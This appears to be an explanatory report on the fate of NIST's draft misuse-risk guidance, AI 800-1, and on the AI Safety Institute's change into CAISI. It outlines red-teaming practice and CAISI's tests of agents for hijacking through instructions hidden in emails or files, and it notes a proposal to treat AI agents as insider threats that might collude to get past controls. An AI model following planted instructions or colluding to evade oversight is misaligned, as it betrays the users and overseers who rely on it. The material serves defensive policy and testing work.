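# What happened to NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models after 2025

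## What was the misuse-risk guidance, and what did it ask developers to do?

NIST AI 800-1 is a draft US government guideline on how companies that build powerful AI models can keep people from using those models to do deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. It published a longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025.

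### NIST and its drafts

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department. It was founded in 1901 and is the country's national measurement institute, according to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*. The profile *NIST*, from the engineers' association IEEE, notes that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. Its guidelines are therefore advice, and a company that disregards one faces no penalty from NIST. A guideline has force only if companies adopt it or a law or contract refers to it.

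NIST explains on its technical publications page that it posts a draft for public comment, then publishes a final version. It may later correct errors in an update or publish a new edition with substantial changes. Every version has its own permanent web link, so a draft remains online whether or not a final version replaces it. If NIST withdraws a publication, a procedure that NIST (2020) adopted for multiple versions calls for a cover page giving the reason and naming any replacement. The procedure sets no deadline for finalizing a draft, so a text can remain a draft for years without breaching it.

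### The order behind the guidance

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for testing AI models and for managing the safety and security of "dual-use foundation models". The institute released its first draft on the deadline, July 26, 2024, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. On the same day, NIST issued final versions of three related documents that it had released as drafts about three months earlier, on April 29.

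Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning it learns from raw material such as text without people labelling each item. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples include making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added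 safeguards to keep users from exploiting these abilities.

The order also told the Commerce Secretary to require companies developing such models to report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". In these tests, testers act as attackers. Until that guidance existed, companies were to report any red-team tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The order did not require developers to follow NIST's advice on managing risk, but NIST's testing guidance was meant to be the standard for the mandatory reports.

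### Misuse risk and marginal risk

The second draft's glossary defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. The size of the risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included harms that already happen, such as sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented, and possible future ones, such as a chemical or biological attack. It left out accidents and the many smaller, specialised models that people can also misuse. The order's definition of a dual-use model includes evasion of human control, but the guidance has no objective or appendix devoted to it.

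The institute applied its advice to *marginal* risk, meaning the additional or novel risk a model brings compared with what an attacker could already do using existing models and other tools. Its cyber appendix gives an example in which attackers spend 20% of their time on one step of an operation, and a new model takes over that step entirely. Each attack then takes 80% of the time it used to, so the same people can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks previously cost their victims, say, $100 million a year, the new estimate is $125 million, and the marginal risk is the $25 million difference, or 0.25 times the baseline.

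The institute acknowledged that real cases will be more complicated. The extra targets may be harder to break into than the earlier ones, which would make the increase smaller than 25%. Lower costs may also attract new attackers, which would make the increase larger. For rare disasters, which have no yearly baseline, the institute suggested multiplying the damage by the *rise* in likelihood that the model causes.

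Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. An expert who can already make a known pathogen in a professional laboratory gains little from a chatbot, so the marginal risk from that person is low even though the total danger is high. Because the baseline includes AI models already on the market, a developer whose new model is only slightly stronger than its rivals' would also record a small marginal risk, however large the combined risk from all those models.

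### The seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives, with 20 practices grouped under them. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out and a list of documentation that a developer could keep for itself or show to others as evidence of what it did. The U.S. AI Safety Institute allowed developers to meet an objective in another way, and suggested that they then explain why their own practice works at least as well.

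Objective 1, *Identify potential misuse risk*, begins before training. The developer forecasts what its planned model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It uses the forecast to draw up threat profiles, each describing a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. One ability may require several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. The institute recommended that developers document the list of profiles, how they chose the profiles and judged that the coverage was adequate, and how they plan to update the list.

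Under Objective 2, *Plan to manage misuse risk*, the developer plans the protections needed for each worrying capability it expects the model to have. It plans early enough to fit them into its budget and timetable. It records its procedure and criteria for choosing the protections, its argument that they are adequate, and what it will do if later tests show they are too weak.

Objective 3, *Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)*, is about theft. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it outside the developer's control. The institute suggested limiting which employees can reach the weights and considering two-party control, so that no insider can act alone. It also said that a developer that relies on secrecy to keep a model safe should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should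 "adjust or halt further development" if that risk rises. The document for this objective is a summary of the security measures in place, preferably with the standards the developer followed.

For Objective 4, *Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments*, the developer tests what the model can do on tasks related to the threat profiles, and it sets a red team to get past the safeguards. The team should have a defined goal, a reason to want to reach it, and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. Attackers may have more time or skill than any test team. The institute's remedy was to give the team extra access or an easier version of the task. For each exercise the developer records:

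- the risk under test and the goal it gave the team
- the team's composition and expertise
- the time, resources and level of access the team had
- a summary of how far the team got.

These results inform the decision on release, which falls under Objective 5, *Mitigate misuse risk before deployments*. If the available safeguards cannot manage the risk adequately, the developer decides whether to change or delay the release. The institute suggested leaving a margin of safety, because after a model is released attackers keep learning how to get around its safeguards and how to make it more capable with other tools. The developer documents why it judged that the risk was adequately managed and that the release was within its own risk tolerance. Each developer sets that tolerance itself, and the guidance did not name a level of risk that no developer should exceed.

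Objective 6, *Monitor and respond to misuse*, applies once a model is released. One of its practices is to set up an incident-response process, in which the developer assigns responsibilities, plans for plausible new kinds of misuse and, where the stakes justify it, runs drills. The developer also keeps a summary of the process and of who does what. To detect misuse, the institute proposed cheap automated scanning, with people checking what the scan picks up. It also proposed that developers publish a safe-harbour policy, promising not to sue or ban researchers who probe a model in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws, and that they pay bounties to people who find flaws.

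Objective 7, *Disclose misuse risk management practices*, centres on a public transparency report. Developers would update it regularly, for example with each major version of a model. The report, which also serves as the documentation for this objective, covers test methods and results, safeguards, and the training data relevant to misuse, in as much detail as the developer can give without helping attackers. Developers would also collect verified cases of misuse in a standard format and share them with incident databases and other developers.

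The institute described the approaches as "still nascent" and the safeguards as often brittle, since a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it. It also warned that following the practices could not guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

### What changed in the second draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The changes that followed appear in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Excluding endnotes, the text grew from about 19 pages to 58, mostly because of three new or greatly expanded subjects.

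An appendix on evaluation describes the available tests, from written questions to laboratory work, and how closely each resembles the harm it is meant to assess. Another appendix applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorted model abilities by their balance of benefit and harm and suggested access rules to match. Help with a literature review has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Step-by-step laboratory guidance may also require proof that the user belongs to an institution. Help with dispersing a harmful agent has very few legitimate uses, so the institute suggested highly restricted access.

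Distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones is harder for cyber misuse, the subject of the last appendix. A request for a phishing message can look like a request for an ordinary outreach email, and an attacker looking for flaws in a program can pose as a programmer who wants to fix them. The institute suggested giving verified defenders a model before everyone else, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. It added that many organisations are slow to install repairs and that some old systems can no longer receive them. Both subject appendices carry a note that their section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text, a sign that the document was still unfinished.

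NIST also said that it had revised the guidance to suit developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Advice about guarding weights or cutting off users is hard to apply to these models, since a developer can hardly recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. NIST responded by recommending stronger measures for models that pose more risk. It added the words "if necessary" to the title of Objective 3 and suggested that developers consider offering a model through an online interface first, to learn what effects it has before making the weights available.

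The second draft has a section for other firms in the supply chain, which the first draft had mentioned only briefly. For example, cloud companies can protect the model weights they store, and sites that host models can prohibit misuse in their terms of service and watch for violations. Companies that build products on someone else's model can start from the risk information the original developer shares. The section also has suggestions for app stores, outside auditors, academics, government agencies and the public.

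The second draft is also less demanding of developers in several places. This change is not in NIST's list of updates, but a practice-by-practice comparison of the two drafts shows it.

| Subject | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match protections to expected abilities, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
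| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose a team for its ability to succeed, with independence as one factor |
| Release when risk is too high | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling | Consider modifying or delaying |
| Development when safeguards fall short | Change the plan significantly, or do not develop the model | Change the plan significantly, with a delay if necessary |
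| Sharing risk practices | Inform independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Inform other developers and firms, as appropriate, to advance the science |

The loss of the thresholds is probably the most important of these changes. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute included the levels of misuse risk a developer considers unacceptable among the records the developer could share. An outsider with that record could compare a release with limits set beforehand. The second draft still asks developers to explain their criteria for choosing protections, but not to say in advance how much risk would be too much. But it kept the advice to halt development when a model is too easy to steal, and its new appendices ask for far more detail about testing than the first draft did.

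NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) opened a second round of comments on January 15, to run until March 15. The notice cited Executive Order 14110 and the statute on NIST's functions as its authority. The draft itself also cited the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 presidential memorandum that told the institute to issue guidance of this kind. The executive order was the first of these to lose force. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, eight weeks before the comment period was due to close.

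## What happened to the draft after the executive order was revoked?

After the revocation, NIST kept the comment period open until March 15, 2025, as planned. Neither a final version nor a withdrawal notice has appeared since.

### The revocation and the review

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which also cancelled many of Biden's other orders (Wiley law firm, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). GAO, the auditing office of Congress, counts more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in the AI order. Those requirements lapsed with it, including the one NIST was drafting AI 800-1 to meet.

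On January 23, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, which covered the work agencies had already done under the revoked order. Section 5(a) required three White House advisers, for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security, to review all of that work and identify any actions that conflicted with or obstructed a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The heads of the agencies concerned then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so, as appropriate and within the law.

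The second draft fell within this review because the institute's request for comments had the revoked order's number in its title. No public record shows whether the advisers looked at the draft or what they concluded. Trump did not require them to publish their findings. He singled out only two documents for change, both memoranda from the White House budget office, and gave the office 60 days to revise them. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* mentions the review in one sentence and gives no result.

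It was unclear how the draft would fare. A reviewer could count its advice to delay risky releases as an obstacle to dominance, because following it would slow companies down. But Trump also named national security among the aims of the new policy, and much of the draft concerns keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers. Discussing Biden's order as a whole, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he did not imagine the new administration would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile actors.

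NIST updated its notice about the second draft on February 4, twelve days after the new order, and kept the invitation to comment by March 15.

### What the commenters asked for

At least three policy organisations published comments after the revocation. All three approved of the draft in general, and two asked NIST to restore things it had removed from the first version.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) makes five requests. The first is to restore the dropped risk thresholds and have companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company could wait for its model's test results and set the limit just above them.

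The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, was more concerned about independence, which the second draft had reduced to one factor among several in choosing a red team. CDT (2025) wanted independent experts to help draw up threat profiles, design tests and serve on red teams, and wanted outside evaluators to see models before release. It argued that employees have a strong interest in how a risk assessment turns out. It accepted that a company must sometimes rely on insiders, for example when a threat profile draws on information too sensitive to share, and objected only to relying on them exclusively. It also asked NIST to say that the experts could be social scientists, who are better placed than engineers to find out how attackers behave.

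Both groups found the advice on record-keeping too vague. The Center for AI Policy asked which records developers should share beyond the public transparency report. CDT asked NIST to state the purpose of each record, because a record for outsiders needs a different form from one for internal use. It also suggested that developers consult the intended readers while writing the records.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), dated March 14, would have widened the draft's scope beyond deliberate misuse by people. The think tank was worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It proposed that developers treat a model as a possible insider threat, since an agent with legitimate access might drift from its task or collude with other agents to get past controls. The Center for AI Policy thought the draft's narrow scope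 was right and asked for a separate document on misalignment and loss of control.

The think tank also drafted a new practice, 6.6, for the objective on monitoring. Developers would track which misuse they caught, which they initially missed and why particular safeguards failed, then adjust their methods and share what they learned. The second draft already covered detection and response, and the new practice would have added a regular check on whether they worked. The think tank also wanted to replace the draft's description of the AI lifecycle, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with seven distinct stages. It thought the existing stages would make it hard to match a safeguard to a stage, because they overlap and need not come in order.

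Some requests were easier to meet. The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. CDT wanted a warning about privacy, since people often type sensitive information into chatbots and a developer looking for misuse could read it. It recommended methods that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated data, and noted that at least one large developer had begun building them. Such data can reveal a pattern of misuse, but the developer must still identify the account to cut off the person responsible.

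These groups wrote as if NIST would finish the guidance. The Center for AI Policy described its changes as ways to strengthen "the final document", and the Institute for Security and Technology thanked NIST for considering its views "as you further refine" the publication. Neither the institute's letter nor CDT's mentions the revocation. In January, NIST had promised to post all relevant comments in regulations.gov docket NIST-2025-0001 and on its own web page about the Biden order.

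### Why the revocation did not cancel the draft

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which no longer have to follow it once it is revoked. AI 800-1 was voluntary, so it placed no obligation on developers that the revocation could lift, and the text could stay published without the order that prompted it. The wording of Executive Order 14179 fits this reading. If revoking the old order had cancelled everything done under it, Trump would not have needed to tell agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any of it.

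NIST also had authority from Congress to continue. Its page on mandates lists two laws that direct it to work on AI guidelines: the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The second calls for support for technical standards and guidelines that promote "safe and trustworthy AI systems". An executive order cannot revoke either law, so NIST could have finished AI 800-1 at any time since January 2025 and still can.

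The institute survived for a similar reason. The Commerce Department had created it under its own long-standing powers, Robusto writes in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Many people connected the institute with the Biden order because the department announced it the day after the order.

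The revocation ended NIST's duty to finish the draft and removed one main intended use for its guidance, which was to serve as the standard for companies' mandatory red-team reports. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring those reports in September 2024 but never issued a final one. As Robusto explains, the proposal was then paused by a freeze on new regulations that Trump ordered on his first day. Without those reports, a final AI 800-1 would have been purely voluntary from the start.

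In those first weeks, before the outcome of the review was known, lawyers and analysts tried to work out which of the Biden order's products would last. Robusto expected finished documents to survive unless the new administration objected to them, and thought guidelines, programmes and regulations were more vulnerable. He said career officials in this position normally stop new work, wind down whatever the review finds disagreeable, and return to normal only once the new administration has reaffirmed a programme. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP that completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace it. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth was less sure, writing in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) that it was unclear how far agencies should halt their work,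 or already had. Robusto's account of what officials usually do most closely matches what happened to AI 800-1, though the match does not establish that this practice was the cause.

### The texts that NIST had already finished

The importance of finishing in time is clearest from the documents NIST released together on July 26, 2024. Three of them were final:

- a profile on generative AI, numbered AI 600-1, which accompanies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk
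- advice on developing AI software securely
- a plan for US engagement in international AI standards.

AI 800-1 came out that day only as a first draft, and Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) gave September 9 as the deadline for comments. A fourth text, on the risks of AI-generated images and other synthetic content, became final on November 20, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI 800-1 was therefore the only one of these five texts that was still incomplete when Trump revoked the order.

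The misuse guidance may have been late because the team that wrote it was new. According to the same page, the Commerce Secretary announced the institute's leaders only in February 2024, less than six months before the first draft was due.

The publications that NIST had already finalized remained final after the revocation, and people can cite them as the agency's settled advice until NIST replaces or withdraws them. CDT did so in March 2025, when it pointed developers to the generative AI profile for risks that AI 800-1 did not cover. AI 800-1 was still a draft, so it could advance only if NIST staff kept working on it, and after January 2025 they had no order to do so.

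NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a one-page summary from that autumn, invited people to use the final guidelines and suggest revisions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. NIST's summary of the plan's recommendations includes work on biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national security risks, but does not mention completing or withdrawing AI 800-1.

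### Is the draft final, withdrawn or dormant?

If NIST had finalised AI 800-1, it would have published a version under that number without the word "draft". If it had withdrawn the text, the cover should carry a withdrawal notice. A dormant draft stays available, with no sign that anyone is working on it. NIST would normally record a decision to finalise or withdraw a draft, but a draft can become dormant without any decision.

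NIST's records from March 2026 contain no sign of a final version. NIST (2026) included both versions of AI 800-1 in a list of current drafts dated March 2, but this does not show that the guidance is still under development, because NIST evidently does not remove old drafts often. The list has 104 entries going back to 2018, and it still includes the first version of AI 800-1 more than a year after the second replaced it. The list also omits AI 800-2, a draft on automated testing that was open for comment that month.

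Similarly, a copy of NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page stored in March 2026 still offered the second draft and asked for comments by March 15, 2025. It also still called the publisher the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which had changed its name in June 2025. NIST had last updated the page on January 17, 2025, three days before the revocation. The copy is decent evidence that NIST had not formally withdrawn the draft by March 2026, since the page is an obvious place for a withdrawal notice. But because NIST had not updated the page for 14 months, the open invitation to comment is weak evidence of what NIST intended.

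NIST had promised to post the comments in two places, one of which was its page about the Biden order. That page now contains only a sentence stating that the order was rescinded, followed by contact details. NIST also removed the links to the July 2024 publications, including the finished ones, so it did not single out the AI 800-1 draft. If NIST posted a notice or comments only in the regulations.gov docket, they would not appear on any of these pages.

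The best evidence on NIST's plans is a set of slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee, dated March 27, 2026. The slide about guidelines from the renamed institute, then called CAISI, lists AI 800-2, AI 800-3 on statistical methods for evaluations, and AI 800-4 on monitoring models after release, but not AI 800-1. The slide's heading, "CAISI Guidelines for AI Evaluations", might explain the omission, since the draft is mainly about managing risk. But the same slide announces upcoming guidelines on the security of AI agents and on preventing distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Neither subject is mainly about evaluation, so a forthcoming final version of AI 800-1 would have fitted beside them. AI 800-1 is also missing from the slide about future work, where NIST promises a revised risk management framework and a reorganised consortium.

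The pace of the work also suggests that it has stopped. The institute took about four months to turn the first round of comments into a second draft, and NIST took about three months to finalise the companion texts. More than 20 months have passed since the second round of comments closed. Some drafts on NIST's own list have stayed unfinished for longer, but this one had been moving quickly.

More recent evidence comes from how NIST numbers its documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), published in November 2026, is a draft update of NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue's number was AI 100-2 and is now SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, but NIST has given that number to a different text, a guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance. It announced the guide on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices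 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the federal government's current term for AI.) NIST labels the guide an initial public draft, whereas a continuation of AI 800-1 would presumably have been a third draft. Two documents are thin evidence of a pattern, but the catalogue shows that NIST has been willing to move an older AI text into the new series, and no such successor to AI 800-1 has appeared.

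AI 800-1 is therefore best described as dormant as of December 2026. The evidence that NIST has not issued a final version is strong, because NIST would have had every reason to announce and list one. The evidence that it has not formally withdrawn the draft is good up to March 2026 but weaker for the months since, when NIST has been renaming and renumbering its AI work. It is harder to tell whether NIST has only paused work on the draft or has quietly abandoned it. The slides make abandonment more likely, but NIST has not confirmed it, and its procedures do not require it to announce that it has stopped work on a draft.

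## How did the institute's mission change?

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave it a new list of tasks. The list still included cyber, biological and chemical misuse, which AI 800-1 also covers in appendices, but as subjects for testing rather than guidance. The department also added a good deal of work on foreign AI and international competition.

### The statement of June 3, 2025

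Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reasons. In it, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He did not say which standards he meant, and the draft guidance, AI 800-1, was not binding.

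The old institute focused on defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Under Biden, leading developers also voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the government's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The table compares that work and the contents of AI 800-1 with the department's list for CAISI.

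| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Advice to developers on preventing misuse, including when to delay a release | Guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems |
| Dangers | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
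| Dealings with companies | Voluntary | Voluntary, with CAISI as industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a subject of AI 800-1 | Their capabilities, adoption, possible backdoors and use for foreign influence |
| Regulation abroad | Not a subject of AI 800-1 | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules on US technology |

CAISI remained part of NIST, was still responsible for writing guidelines and still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The clearest loss was safety as a general aim. The word "safety" appears in the department's release only in the institute's old name, and the tasks refer to security instead. Evaluations of national security risks would not obviously cover sexual images made without consent.

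For AI 800-1, the wording of the guidance task matters most. In computing, security usually means protecting a system from attackers, for example by keeping thieves from taking a model's weights or stopping a stranger from taking over an AI agent by email. In misuse, the system may work as its developer built it while someone uses it to harm other people. The two overlap, since a person who uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards is attacking the model to misuse it. The new task could therefore be read broadly enough to cover all of AI 800-1. A narrow reading would still cover the objective on theft and much of the advice on red teams, but the threat profiles and the public transparency report would be hard to fit under it.

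Misuse falls more clearly under the task on evaluations, where the department told CAISI to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable" risks. The department did not define "demonstrable", but it probably meant risks that testers can show in an existing model rather than risks that are only predicted. Objective 1 of AI 800-1 involves forecasts made before training, so it does not fit well with that emphasis. But the department applied the word only to evaluations, not to guidelines.

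Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described CAISI as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In an opinion piece that July, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The methods were still testing and voluntary cooperation, which fits MacKenzie's reading, but the stated purpose fits Carvao's better, since Lutnick presented the change as relief for innovators.

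### What the AI Action Plan added

Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended policies. NIST counts over 25 that name it directly. Its slides of March 2026 quote the ones it was working on, some of them for CAISI and others for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. They include recommendations to:

- build national security evaluations and keep them up to date
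- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, publishing the results as appropriate
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- create technical standards for high-security AI data centres
- measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture.

Some of this overlaps with AI 800-1, whose Objectives 3 and 4 cover the theft of model weights and tests for dangerous abilities. But AI 800-1 was written for developers, while the evaluation guidelines requested in the plan, as NIST quotes it, are meant to benefit federal agencies.

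The plan also shaped how NIST presented its work. In the slides, NIST justifies most projects by quoting the Action Plan. None of the quoted recommendations covers advice to developers on managing misuse, so AI 800-1 had no obvious support among them. This did not necessarily rule it out, since NIST planned guidelines on distillation, which none of those recommendations covers either.

### Access for the government's testers

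In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five areas of focus to NIST's advisory committee. They were supporting AI adoption across the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping organisations deploy US AI securely, and protecting that AI from adversaries. Preventing people from misusing American models was part of the testing programme rather than a separate area. In that programme, NIST still used "dual-use capabilities" to describe the cyber, chemical and biological abilities it assessed.

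The testing depends on agreements with developers. The slides list three memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, alongside the UK's AI institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later reached agreements with CAISI. Such a memorandum can give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. It can also waive the developer's terms of service so that government testers may try to break the safeguards. CAISI shares its results confidentially with the developer to help improve the safeguards and testing methods.

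AI 800-1 recommended safe-harbour policies and transparency reports that would have been open to outsiders. Under the memoranda, a government partner gets permission to probe a model, and the results stay confidential. Confidentiality lets a developer give CAISI details that would help attackers if they became public, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence of whether a company acted on what the testers found.

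CAISI had a second set of agreements, for joint research and data sharing. Its partners included the evaluation group METR, the data company Scale AI, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. More than 290 other organisations took part through NIST's AI consortium. The agreements gave CAISI access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data on how AI is spreading through the economy. The economic data was more useful for the new interest in adoption than for any work on misuse.

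Within the government, CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The other members are the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They supply expertise that a small measurement office lacks, for example in weapons or disease, and the taskforce passes its findings to partners in the national security agencies. Developers can use the confidential results they receive from CAISI and officials can use the taskforce's findings, but neither arrangement produces general advice that a company outside the agreements could follow.

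### How CAISI compared Chinese and American models

CAISI runs four kinds of test. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and national security evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. CAISI also quickly assesses new Chinese models and checks how well AI agents resist attack. By March 2026, its work on China included a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a separate finding that those models advance Communist Party narratives.

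The most detailed example of the method is the testing of agents for *hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a shared file. An agent told to summarise a user's messages may then follow the hidden instructions and, for example, forward private documents. To study this safely, CAISI built an imitation of Google's Workspace office programs and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic user files. CAISI published the first experiments in a technical blog post in January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, so this work began before the change of mission and continued after it.

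A test with a fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will change the attack and try again. CAISI therefore built an automated red-teaming system based on evolutionary search, which tries many variants of an attack, keeps the more successful ones, alters them and repeats. CAISI used the system to measure how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model, which is more informative than whether one particular attack worked.

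NIST reported that the system found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. It is sensible to compare models by how much effort an attack takes, since almost any model may fail if an attacker has unlimited attempts. But the result comes from an agency whose stated aims include promoting US AI abroad, which is a reason for outside researchers to repeat it. CAISI made that easier by releasing its improved code for testing hijacking.

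Hijacking also illustrates the centre's emphasis on security. The attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the person who relies on the agent, so resistance to hijacking would do little to stop misuse by users, which AI 800-1 mainly addresses.

### A testing system the public cannot see

In 2026 the White House took a larger role in testing. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order also set up a voluntary framework for developers. Under this framework, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA would apply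 the benchmark, and developers could ask in advance whether a model still in development would probably qualify.

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Any developer could read in AI 800-1 what the government considered a careful release, but developers outside the new framework cannot read the government's current view.

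CAISI's own reports also became scarcer. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from unnamed people that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The Associated Press confirmed in November that the reports had stopped, and said that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The halt does not seem to cover guidance on methods, because on November 24 NIST asked for comments on a new draft from the centre.

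The centre lost two directors over the same months. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

Press reports from the autumn describe growing White House control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October 12 report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the planned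 move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources but describe the same direction of change. Formally, the centre still belonged to NIST, which put its name on the draft of November 24.

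### The second renaming

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the effort to replace it from that launch through an online poll to a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, in which Trump settled on "super intelligence". A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs the executive branch to use the new term wherever the law permits and to "not acknowledge" the old one.

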